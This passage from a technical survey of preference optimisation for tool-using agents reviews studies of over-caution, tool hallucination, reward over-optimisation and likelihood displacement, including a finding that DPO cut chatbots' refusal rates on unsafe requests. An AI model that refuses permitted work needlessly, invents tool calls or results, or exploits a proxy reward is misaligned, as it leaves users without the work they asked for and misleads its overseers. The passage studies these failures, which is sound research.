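The pairs with an available tool are meant to prevent over-caution. DPO removed a little over 60% of the hallucination that reinforcement learning had added, but also nearly half of the gain in reward. After DPO, the model still earns more reward than the original, but it also hallucinates more, by 21 points in the no-tool test and 17 in the distractor test.

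DPO's repair was modestly better than a crude alternative. Sending a random 48% of requests to the original model and the rest to ReCall-7B would give the same average reward as DPO, 0.34, with hallucination rates of about 64% and 78%. DPO's rates are only seven or eight points lower.

The paper suggests that the lost reward is due to over-caution, which is plausible. But the reward doesn't distinguish a needless refusal from a badly made call, so DPO may instead have damaged the model's ability to carry out long tasks.

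### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Supporting the claim that this trade-off is unavoidable would take many training runs with different data and settings, in which less hallucination always came with less reward. *The Reasoning Trap* reports one DPO run and does not give the number of pairs, the mix of the two situations, or the value of β. Its abstract makes a stronger claim than its discussion of the results, which describes DPO as promising and calls for further research. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), a commentary on several studies of reasoning models, nevertheless repeats the stronger claim, describing a trade-off with no known resolution.

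The 8-billion-parameter model that Ross and colleagues trained on When2Call is a partial counterexample, since it almost stopped calling unavailable tools without losing call accuracy. But its hallucination rate doesn't count invented answers, and its call accuracy was measured on short tasks, whereas SynTool's problems need several tools.

A closer counterexample appeared before either study. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (2024) presents Relign, which gives the agent two extra actions, one for requesting different tools and one for talking to the user. The model first learns when to use them through SFT on 10,000 ToolBench tasks, 3,000 with the wrong tools and 3,000 missing a required detail. It then attempts tasks, and GPT-4o sorts its actions at each step into correct calls, deferrals (the two new actions) and hallucinated calls. DPO trains the model to prefer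 a correct call to a deferral, and either of these to a hallucinated call.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, for which Relign used about 14,000 pairs. The reliable pass rate is a stricter version of ToolBench's pass rate, meant to exclude successes that depend on hallucinated results.

| Training | Tool hallucination | Reliable pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool-use SFT | 49.2% | 65.1% |
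| Then SFT on deferrals | 25.7% | 67.5% |
| Then DPO, without SFT on deferrals | 45.4% | 67.9% |
| Then both (Relign) | 17.6% | 73.0% |

These averages include tasks that the agent cannot solve, where deferring raises its score, so results on APIBench, a separate test of API calls, are more informative. When the prompt contained the right API, Relign raised a Llama model's call accuracy by 1.7 to 2.8 points on three sets of tasks and lowered its hallucination rate on all three. GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and judged the ToolBench results, which may have inflated those scores, but they show nothing like the loss of reward after ReCall-7B's repair.

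### Possible reasons for the different results

The starting model may matter most. ReCall-7B failed every distractor request, so its chance of an honest refusal on these requests was probably no more than about 1%. Relign's DPO pairs come from the model's own samples, and DPO barely helped until SFT had taught the model to defer. Likelihood displacement could also have lowered the probability of the refusals DPO was meant to encourage. Training ReCall-7B on honest refusals with SFT before DPO would test this explanation.

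The balance of the pairs could matter just as much. If a model cannot tell whether the right tool is available, the pairs act as conflicting preferences about the same situation. An even split between refusing and calling leaves the odds of refusing unchanged. If 60% of the pairs favour refusing, the DPO loss is lowest when those odds have grown about 58-fold at β = 0.1, but only 2.25-fold at β = 0.5. Real models can partly tell the situations apart, so the shift should be smaller, but ReCall-7B called tools almost regardless of what was available. Its repair could therefore have depended heavily on β and the balance of the pairs, neither of which the paper reports.

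The pairs also don't teach ReCall-7B to call tools well. When a tool is available, the rejected response is always a refusal, so no pair compares a correct call with a faulty one. When2Call includes many such comparisons. Adding them to ReCall-7B's data would show whether the lost reward came from worse calls.

*The Reasoning Trap* also differs from Relign in comparing whole responses rather than single steps. DPO may therefore have penalised sound parts of ReCall-7B's rejected responses, such as a sensible plan for using a tool, along with the invented call. Training on pairs that share their opening reasoning and differ only in the decision would test this explanation.

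The choice of loss is a less convincing explanation. When2Call used RPO, with a low KL penalty of 0.05 working best, but Relign and *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* both used ordinary DPO. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* applied it, with β = 0.05, to ReTool-32B, a model that had already been trained to use tools by reinforcement learning. On school mathematics, the model's calls per problem fell from 2.5 to 0.5 and its accuracy rose from 87.3% to 94.2%. Those were needless calls to a real tool, which are probably easier to train away than calls to invented tools. Still, the result shows that DPO does not always make an agent less capable, even when the starting model was trained by reinforcement learning.

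### Rewarding refusal by difficulty

Reinforcement learning can also include refusal from the start. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a value in between for a refusal.

A fixed reward for refusing worked badly, because refusing is much easier than searching. When training began without SFT, a reward of 0.05 led the agent to refuse 99.9% of questions. After SFT on examples of successful searching, the agent refused only 24%, even with a reward of 0.2. The effect of the data mix was equally unpredictable. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the agent refused 52% of test questions without the initial SFT and 2% with it.

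Their method, AWA-RL, sets the reward separately for each question, starting from

$$1 - p^{\gamma}$$

where $p$ is the model's earlier success rate on that question, with a floor of 5%. If this estimate is accurate, refusing pays when $p$ is below 50% at γ = 1, but only below about 25% at γ = 0.2. A further adjustment lowers the reward when the agent refuses more often than expected and raises it when the agent refuses too little. The table gives approximate results per 1,000 questions for agents that began with SFT.

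| Reward for refusing | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 12 | 436 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 488 | 239 | 273 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 529 | 192 | 279 |

AWA-RL avoids nearly seven wrong answers for each correct one it loses. The fixed reward leaves about as many wrong answers but loses almost three times as many correct ones. The size of this trade-off depends heavily on how the reward treats easy and hard questions. The same may be true of preference pairs, which could favour refusal only on questions the model usually gets wrong.

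### Renamed tools

Methods for reducing tool errors can also fail when the tools change. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) retested Relign and four other methods on tasks where a suitable tool was always available, sometimes with a new name, description or arguments. Relign reduced a Llama model's rate of choosing a wrong or non-existent tool from 22.8% to 14.6% with the original definitions, but increased it from 50.4% to 55.2% when the tools were renamed. Averaged over six versions of the tasks, the error rate rose from 41.4% to 42.4%. The other four methods showed the same pattern.

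Qi and colleagues conclude that these methods move hallucination elsewhere instead of reducing it. That conclusion depends on how much weight each version gets, since five of the six change the tools in some way. By their figures, Relign would help the Llama model overall if more than about a quarter of its requests used the original definitions. But an agent that encounters unfamiliar tools every day could do worse, and tests that keep the training format would not show this.

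They trace the problem to a habit in the models they tested, which tended to produce the same tool name for a given request even without a tool list. Errors rose sharply when the list conflicted with this habit. Their alternative, EscapeGuard, doesn't change the model's parameters. A small classifier checks the model's internal activations for signs of such a conflict, and when it finds them, the software strengthens the model's attention to the names and descriptions on the list. This lowered the average error rate across the versions by 23.7 points. Because the correct tool was always on the list, the experiment doesn't show whether EscapeGuard would help a model report that it has no suitable tool.

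### Checks outside the model

Some of this training may be unnecessary, because ordinary software can detect calls to nonexistent tools. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that methods for choosing among real tools usually assume this check is already in place, and proposes checking every call against the registered tools and their arguments.

*ToolRLA* (2026) combines a check on tool names with training. The prompt lists every valid tool, and a call to any other name returns an error message with the valid names. About 5% of the SFT examples show an agent making this mistake and then correcting it. Together with GRPO, these measures reduced calls to invented tools from about 8% to under 1%.

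This kind of check doesn't reduce the agent's skill, but it would catch only some of the failures in *The Reasoning Trap*. The sensor tool in the driver's request is real, so the check would allow a call to it. The invented restaurant address appeared in an ordinary message without a tool call, so the software would have nothing to check.

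## Over-optimisation experiments on DPO, IPO and SLiC

After DPO, the model in *The Reasoning Trap* invented fewer tools but also earned less reward on its tasks. The reward may have fallen because training moved the model too far from where it started. In over-optimisation, the training objective keeps improving while real performance gets worse. Researchers first measured over-optimisation in systems with a separate reward model, where the cause is easier to see.

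### Over-optimising a reward model

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so it sometimes gives a poor output a high score. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring outputs and therefore tends to find these errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect with two reward models. A fixed "gold" model stood in for human judges, and a "proxy" model learned from its preferences. As reinforcement learning raised the proxy's score, the gold score first rose and then fell.

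Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - b\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy and its dataset. The gain peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. A model with about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the best one is therefore no better than the starting model. Adding a KL penalty during training did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence.

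It was unclear whether DPO would behave the same way. It has no separate reward model to exploit and generates no new outputs during training. But its policy is by construction the best policy for its own implicit reward, so any error in that reward directly affects the policy.

### The 2024 experiments

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each already trained on the task with SFT. They then trained each model with DPO, IPO or SLiC for one pass over 92,000 preference pairs. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven values of β, which produced a wide range of KL divergences.

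GPT-4 Turbo judged each model's summaries of 256 unseen posts against summaries from the dataset. A win rate from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. In the runs with the weakest constraints, it peaked within the first quarter of the data, then declined while the divergence kept growing. At 128 pairs per update, a quarter of the data is only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150.

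IPO was less prone to this decline and ended with lower KL divergence at the same β. SLiC behaved much like DPO, although SLiC and IPO had the same target gap in these experiments, $h = 1/\beta$. A finite target was therefore not enough to prevent over-optimisation. IPO may have done better because it also reduces a gap that exceeds the target.

Results also varied with model size. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point, performed worst and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The largest model showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO.

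The formula from the reward-model experiments also fitted these win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the rise and fall in win rate than for this particular formula.

Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly predicted the win rate well, so a developer watching these usual training statistics would have missed the decline.

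DPO is also known to make outputs longer, so Rafailov and colleagues tried penalising length. The penalty changed the curves but did not prevent over-optimisation. The smallest model's implicit reward tracked length much more closely than the larger models' did. The researchers suggest that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features of the data.

### Actions that no one compared

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the limited coverage of the preference pairs. Each pair constrains only the two actions it contains, and there are vastly more possible outputs than pairs. Many policies can therefore have the same loss, including some that give most of their probability to outputs that appear in no pair.

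Mei Davis's opening state shows how this can happen. At β = 0.1, the IPO loss from the previous comparison is zero whenever "ask" is about 44.5 times as likely as "search". The loss therefore does not distinguish an agent that asks 82% of the time and searches 2% of the time from one that asks 0.445% of the time, searches 0.01% of the time and otherwise answers from general knowledge.

This shows that the loss permits a bad policy, but not that training will produce one. Training on this pair could never make "answer" that likely in the earlier example with four independent logits, but it could in a real network, where parameters are shared.

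To see where the probability goes, the researchers trained a small network to choose among 27 routes through a tree. The network first learned three routes by SFT, then trained on a single preference pair. All three losses moved substantial probability to routes missing from the data. Repeated DPO runs gave different results, as expected if many solutions fit the pair equally well.

They also offer a token-level explanation. DPO implicitly gives each token a value that depends on the values of all the tokens that could follow it, including those absent from the data. When β is small, the highest-valued continuation dominates this calculation, so a single overestimate can have a large effect.

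### Later tests and remedies

Later work found the same decline in newer models. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trained Llama-3.2-3B on the same kind of summaries and used a gold reward model as the judge. At β = 0.01, DPO and several modified versions of it peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse.

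In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters as chatbots. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the best DPO setting beat the SFT model in an estimated 73% of comparisons, while the worst settings did worse than it. The best learning rate and β for one model or dataset were often poor choices for another.

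They also confirmed that the loss is a poor guide to which settings will do well. On average, the setting with the lowest validation loss performed slightly worse than the midpoint between the best and worst settings. Chat quality measured after 20% to 30% of training was a better guide.

Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to how DPO restrains the policy. With $h$ again standing for the difference between the two changes in log-probability, the DPO loss near $h = 0$ is approximately

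$$\log 2 - \frac{\beta h}{2} + \frac{\beta^2 h^2}{8}$$

The squared term acts like a KL penalty if the compared actions come from the current policy. With a fixed dataset, it restrains the policy only on outputs that the reference model tends to produce, so it becomes less effective as the policy shifts to other outputs.

Their remedy gives less weight to pairs whose actions the model has become less likely to produce, so training gradually has less effect. It prevented the decline in the summary experiments. On a chat dataset, replies from the model trained this way beat the dataset's preferred replies 74.0% of the time according to GPT-4, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

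In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) instead change the penalty. They argue that a KL penalty is too weak for actions the reference model rarely takes. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an action up to 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model.

Their method, χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the square of an action's probability ratio. In practice it changes one line of DPO. With $z = \pi_\theta(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$, the implicit reward becomes

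$$\hat r(s,a) = \beta\,(z + \log z)$$

where DPO has only $\beta\log z$. The largest possible increase in an action's probability is now of the order of 11-fold instead of 22,000-fold.

In one of their examples, the reference model takes a safe action with reward ½ half the time. It takes each of two rare actions 5% of the time, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, and the rest of the time it takes other actions with reward 0. If the data contains neither rare action, the learned reward may have their values swapped. At β = 0.1, the DPO policy then takes the worthless rare action 94% of the time, and the average reward falls from the reference model's 0.30 to 0.03. The χPO policy takes it 26% of the time but also takes the safe action more often than the reference model does, so the average reward rises to 0.36.

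The researchers then compared the two methods on Reddit summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates after one, two and four passes through the data.

| β | Passes | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
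| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

χPO is much more forgiving of a small β or long training, but it offers little advantage over one pass of DPO at a sensible setting. It also declined after four passes at β = 0.05. In the chat experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, it scored 67.2%, below ordinary DPO. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the method to noisy and private labels.

The theory behind χPO assumes that the reference model produced the actions in the pairs. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out that this is often false, because developers train small models on larger models' outputs. Agentic-DPO and CSO also take their chosen actions from an expert, so the theory would not cover their pairs either.

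Barla and colleagues train several copies of the model on separate parts of the data. An output can become likely only if every copy gives it a reasonable probability, adjusted to a common scale. The method improved on DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, but generating text requires several copies, and exact sampling takes longer when they disagree. Their proof covers only a simplified setting with finite lists of prompts and responses.

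Adding an SFT term, as Agentic-DPO does, is a less certain remedy. Huang and colleagues prove that it can fail, and it did not prevent the decline at β = 0.01 in the summary experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. These results may not apply to Agentic-DPO, whose SFT term far outweighs its preference term.

More data allows more optimisation, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

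$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which doubles the useful divergence but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Their experiments used separate reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons, so the rule may not hold exactly for DPO.

### Tool names, arguments and unfamiliar states

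There seem to be no published experiments that plot an agent's task success against KL divergence after DPO. The closest evidence is the collapse in Song and colleagues' single-step training, which gentler settings largely reversed, and TP-LLaMA's worse results with more data. Over-optimisation, poor labels or ordinary overfitting could explain either result, so what follows is inference.

Over-optimisation could leave an agent calling the right tool with arguments that no pair ever compared. The choice of tool itself seems safer than writing a summary, because the options are few. With ten tools, 45 comparisons would cover every pair of tool names in a given state. Arguments vary far more, and a five-digit postcode alone has 100,000 possible values. Software can reject a tool name that isn't on the list, but it may accept an invented postcode that looks valid.

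The short list of tools offers less protection than it seems, because a single pair per state leaves most options uncompared. Whether the model treats the uncompared options sensibly depends on what it learned from other states.

### How divergence adds up over an attempt

An agent's KL divergence over a whole attempt is the sum of the divergences at its decisions, averaged over the attempts that the trained policy makes:

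$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{attempt}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

The tools' responses cancel out, as they do in the DPO loss for whole trajectories. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar sum that gives later steps less weight.

Suppose each decision diverges by 0.2 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). In Davis's opening state, this is enough to raise the probability of asking from 15% to about 37% and lower that of searching from 50% to about 24%. Over twenty decisions, the total is 4 nats. A standard inequality limits the change in any event's probability to about 32 percentage points at 0.2 nats, but at 4 nats it allows any change.

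A divergence of 4 nats is not necessarily harmful. A summary's divergence also adds up over its tokens, and Nguyen and colleagues' method settled at around 30 nats without a decline in quality. For an agent, where the divergence occurs matters more than the total, because twenty small improvements could add up to the same divergence as one disastrous change to a refund.

*Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far a model diverged from a reference policy at each turn of a conversation. The divergence levelled off instead of continuing to grow. This makes runaway drift less of a concern, but a constant divergence of 0.2 nats per turn still adds up to 4 nats after twenty turns.

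The larger risk may be that early changes lead the agent to unfamiliar states. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) argues that limits on single decisions leave an agent open to compounding errors once it leaves the expert's path. The paper instead constrains how often the agent reaches each state and takes each action there, which encourages actions that lead back to that path.

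### Habits that win each comparison

An agent trained on decision-level pairs can also learn a habit that helps at any one step but makes it fail the task if repeated at every step. Take the earlier task of ten decisions, each right 95% of the time. Suppose an extra lookup before each decision raises this to 97%, and the agent has a limit of 15 steps.

| Extra lookups | Steps needed | Tasks completed |
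|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 60% |
| 1 | 11 | 61% |
| 5 | 15 | 66% |
| 10 | 20 | 0% |

At every decision, looking something up first beats acting at once, provided the agent otherwise behaves as before. Replay could therefore label all ten pairs correctly for the old policy. But if training teaches the agent to look something up every time, it runs out of steps and never finishes, so the labels are wrong for the new policy.

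Fresh pairs from the updated agent could correct this overuse of lookups, because an extra lookup would start to lose comparisons once steps were scarce, provided the replays had the same step limit as the real task. Pairs of whole trajectories would also penalise an attempt that ran out of steps, which is one advantage over pairs of single decisions. A judge that sees only the next result would probably miss the problem, since a lookup rarely looks like a mistake.

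Researchers have measured such habits directly, though mainly after reinforcement learning. According to *What Broke & Why*, agents trained without a reward for efficiency made many redundant searches and did not become more accurate. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* compared models on mathematics problems they could usually solve alone. Models trained with reinforcement learning to use tools averaged 1.42 calls per problem, compared with 0.86 for ordinary open models. Rewarding efficiency as well as correct answers cut tool-call turns by about two thirds in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy.

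*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could teach agents to choose a tool because of superficial wording in the request. This effect largely disappeared when the wording matched the right kind of task less than about 80% of the time. Rewarding the agent for using a tool only when necessary removed the habit without reducing performance. If DPO behaves similarly, a dataset in which the preferred response nearly always includes a lookup could teach the model to look things up by habit instead of judging when to do so.

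The clearest DPO evidence comes from *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, where training on pairs that always favoured fewer calls sharply reduced tool use. Training on pairs that consistently favour lookups could plausibly increase it, but no experiment here has tested that.

High tool use after DPO does not show that the preference pairs caused it, because models often call tools heavily before DPO. In tests by Sun and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks by default. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) allowed agents eight actions to answer questions that required two linked facts. It also asked them whether each search result was useful, in a copy of the conversation so that the question would not affect their behaviour. Judging results useless rarely led the agents to stop searching. Measuring DPO's contribution would require counting the steps and the attempts that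 hit the limit before and after training.

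## Likelihood displacement and the ToolGraph training runs

A preference gap can widen while both actions become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports a test in which DPO lowered a small chatbot's log-probability for the chosen replies by 11.90 and for the rejected ones by 26.35. The loss improved because the gap grew by 14.45. But the chosen replies became about 150,000 times less likely, while the log-probability of the model's most probable output rose by 5.85.

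Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign when the lost probability goes to outputs about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. The effect would be benign if Mei Davis's agent became less likely to write a particular question because it now words the question differently. It would be catastrophic if the agent searched with an invented identifier instead, because training would have reversed the decision it was supposed to teach.

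### Why the effect needs shared parameters

In the earlier example, each of the agent's four actions had its own logit. With separate logits, a small DPO step changes the chosen action's log-probability in proportion to $1 - \pi(a_w \mid s) + \pi(a_l \mid s)$, the same factor that makes likely mistakes more useful in Agentic-DPO. This factor cannot be negative, because no probability exceeds 1, so the step cannot make the chosen action less likely.

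In a real network, the two actions share parameters. Let $\phi_w$ be the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability, the direction in which a change to the parameters raises it fastest, and let $\phi_l$ be the same for the rejected action. A DPO step moves the parameters along $\phi_w - \phi_l$. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) works out what such a step does to individual tokens. For whole actions, the changes in log-probability are proportional to

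$$\text{chosen: } \|\phi_w\|^2 - \phi_w\cdot\phi_l \qquad\qquad \text{rejected: } \phi_w\cdot\phi_l - \|\phi_l\|^2$$

The first minus the second is $\|\phi_w - \phi_l\|^2$, so a small step never narrows the gap. But the chosen action becomes less likely whenever $\phi_w\cdot\phi_l$ exceeds $\|\phi_w\|^2$. For example, with $\phi_w = (1, 0)$ and $\phi_l = (2, 1)$, the change is 1 − 2 = −1 for the chosen action and 2 − 5 = −3 for the rejected one, so both fall while the gap widens by 2.

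This can happen only when the gradients of the chosen and rejected actions' log-probabilities point in similar directions and the chosen action's gradient is shorter. A log-probability's gradient tends to shrink as the probability approaches 1, so actions that the agent already gets right may be especially prone to this. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this coupling gradient entanglement and notes that it can also make the rejected action more likely along with the chosen one.

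Similar answers in different pairs can also interfere with each other. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, took one gradient step on a single pair. The chosen reply became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and the probability of unrelated replies barely changed. When they took one step on a whole dataset, many chosen replies became less likely, which they attribute partly to similarities in meaning between replies. Agent data is prone to this problem because the same call can be the chosen answer in one pair and the rejected answer in another. For example, fetching Davis's order is right at step 4 but a wasteful repeat at step 7.

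### Experiments with one-word answers

A single pair can be enough to cause likelihood displacement if training continues for longer. Razin and colleagues asked models to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement. They ran SFT on the preferred word, then trained each model with DPO on one prompt with one preferred and one rejected word. This setup ruled out several earlier explanations, such as interference between examples or between the tokens of a long answer.

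The table shows how far the preferred word's probability fell at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Training pair | Preferred word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", variants of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "Yes" |
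| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "Sure" |

When the two words had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants, such as "Yes" with a leading space. When they had similar meanings, the probability often went to words that meant the opposite.

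A simplified picture shows why. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, its hidden embedding, and multiplies this by each token's vector to get that token's logit. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the vectors were single numbers on a scale of agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the direction is −1 − (−2) = +1, which is towards "Yes".

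Suppose the model starts with "No" at 85%, "Yes" at 10% and "Never" at 5%. One step of size 1 raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2. "No" is now at 53%, "Yes" at 46% and "Never" at 1%. After another such step, the model says "Yes" 86% of the time. The preference loss falls at both steps, because "No" goes from 17 times as likely as "Never" to about 126 times as likely. The vectors in real models have thousands of dimensions, but Razin and colleagues prove that the same kind of inner product determines which tokens gain most.

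They found similar results without the initial SFT, and with IPO in place of DPO. A finite target gap therefore does not prevent displacement.

### A score for similar pairs

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. If $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one, then

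$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the gradient condition above, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts more displacement. The derivation treats the hidden embeddings as parameters that training can change freely, so the score needed testing on real models.

For each of several models, the researchers ranked the pairs in two chatbot datasets by CHES score and took five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained the model separately on each group. On the main dataset, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Training on high-scoring groups made the chosen answers much less likely, while training on low-scoring groups made them more likely.

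Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, did not predict displacement. Two answers can therefore have similar wording without causing displacement, and answers that share few words can still have similar embeddings. The score also depends on length, because the inner products between current models' embeddings are nearly always positive, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms.

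### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chatbots refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model generated two replies to every request, and a judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one reply was a refusal, it became the preferred reply. Otherwise, a reward model selected the preferred reply.

DPO had the opposite effect. On the training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on test requests. The models started out fairly cautious, so both replies were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. Training a model to prefer one refusal over another resembled training it to prefer "No" over "Never".

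The refusal rate fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals, and also when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals. An agent developer could easily create similar data by pairing two questions to Davis that differ only in wording. Agentic-DPO may do so if its software treats two wordings as different decisions. Its SFT anchor could then be important for keeping the question likely.

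### Tool calls that differ by one argument

None of these experiments used tool calls, so we can only infer how their results apply to near-identical calls. Suppose the chosen call looks up Davis with the postcode "80217" and the rejected one has "80271". The shared opening cancels in the preference gap, as it does with When2Call's damaged calls, so no term in the loss directly keeps the tool's name or the customer's name likely.

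The hidden embeddings of the two calls would probably be similar too, which would put the CHES score close to zero, about its maximum when $H_w$ and $H_l$ have equal length. Training could then lower the probability of both postcodes and raise the probability of a third postcode or a different action.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* proves, for a simplified case, that lowering the probability of one output always raises the probability of the most likely remaining output. In Davis's opening state, this could mean more searches with a guessed identifier. In Razin and colleagues' account, the probability instead goes to whatever lies in the direction from the rejected action to the chosen one, which is harder to predict.

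Displacement that would be harmless in a chatbot could break a tool call. Software may reject a tool name with the wrong capital letter, while a user won't mind if "Yes" becomes "yes". *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) found that very large drops in the likelihood of a few tokens caused much of the displacement in chatbot replies. If tool calls behave similarly, a single argument could become very unlikely while the rest of the call stays about as likely as before.

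Two studies also suggest that near-identical calls can be useful training data. Ross and colleagues used thousands of damaged calls as rejected actions, and their 8-billion-parameter model kept its call accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained on pairs of calls that differed by a few tokens and reported large gains on ToolBench tasks. Displacement may have been small or harmless in both cases, or other parts of the training may have offset it.

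The closest direct test in tool use uses GRPO rather than DPO. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. As a 3-billion-parameter model improved, more of its failed attempts began with a good search. By step 140, about 60% did, judging by whether the search found the same documents as in a successful attempt. GRPO penalised these searches along with the later mistakes.

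In a typical run, correct answers became less likely from about step 60, while the reward kept rising. Their probability dropped sharply at around step 120, and the model later began to write nonsense. Without a remedy, training collapsed within 300 steps for all four models tested.

Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies only when an action from an attempt with at least average reward becomes less likely, and only to the tokens responsible. This prevented the collapse in all four models. For the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the average score over seven question sets from 0.396, measured at the best point before the collapse, to 0.483. Decision-level DPO pairs avoid part of this problem because they can leave a good first search out of the comparison.

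### Remedies and their evidence

Filtering has the most direct evidence. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it, and the increase was larger than with an SFT term added to the loss on the full dataset. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more brought the problem back.

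Discarding at least 85% of the data is hard to justify when there are only a few hundred replayed pairs and each takes a lot of resources to produce. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, also object that similar pairs still contain useful information. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model, checks whether each one makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update. A change that lowers both probabilities therefore doesn't count as an improvement.

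DPO-Positive, from the 2024 Smaug project, keeps every pair but changes the loss. According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), it adds a term that keeps log-probabilities high, because DPO can do badly on pairs that differ by only a few edits. Many pairs of tool calls are this similar. Razin and colleagues group DPO-Positive with methods that add an SFT term. That approach worked less well than filtering in their refusal test, but they did not test DPO-Positive there. Cal-DPO goes further by giving the chosen action its own target.

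Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the push on the rejected answer. They multiply its implicit reward by a factor $f$ slightly below 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w - f\,\hat r_l\big)$$

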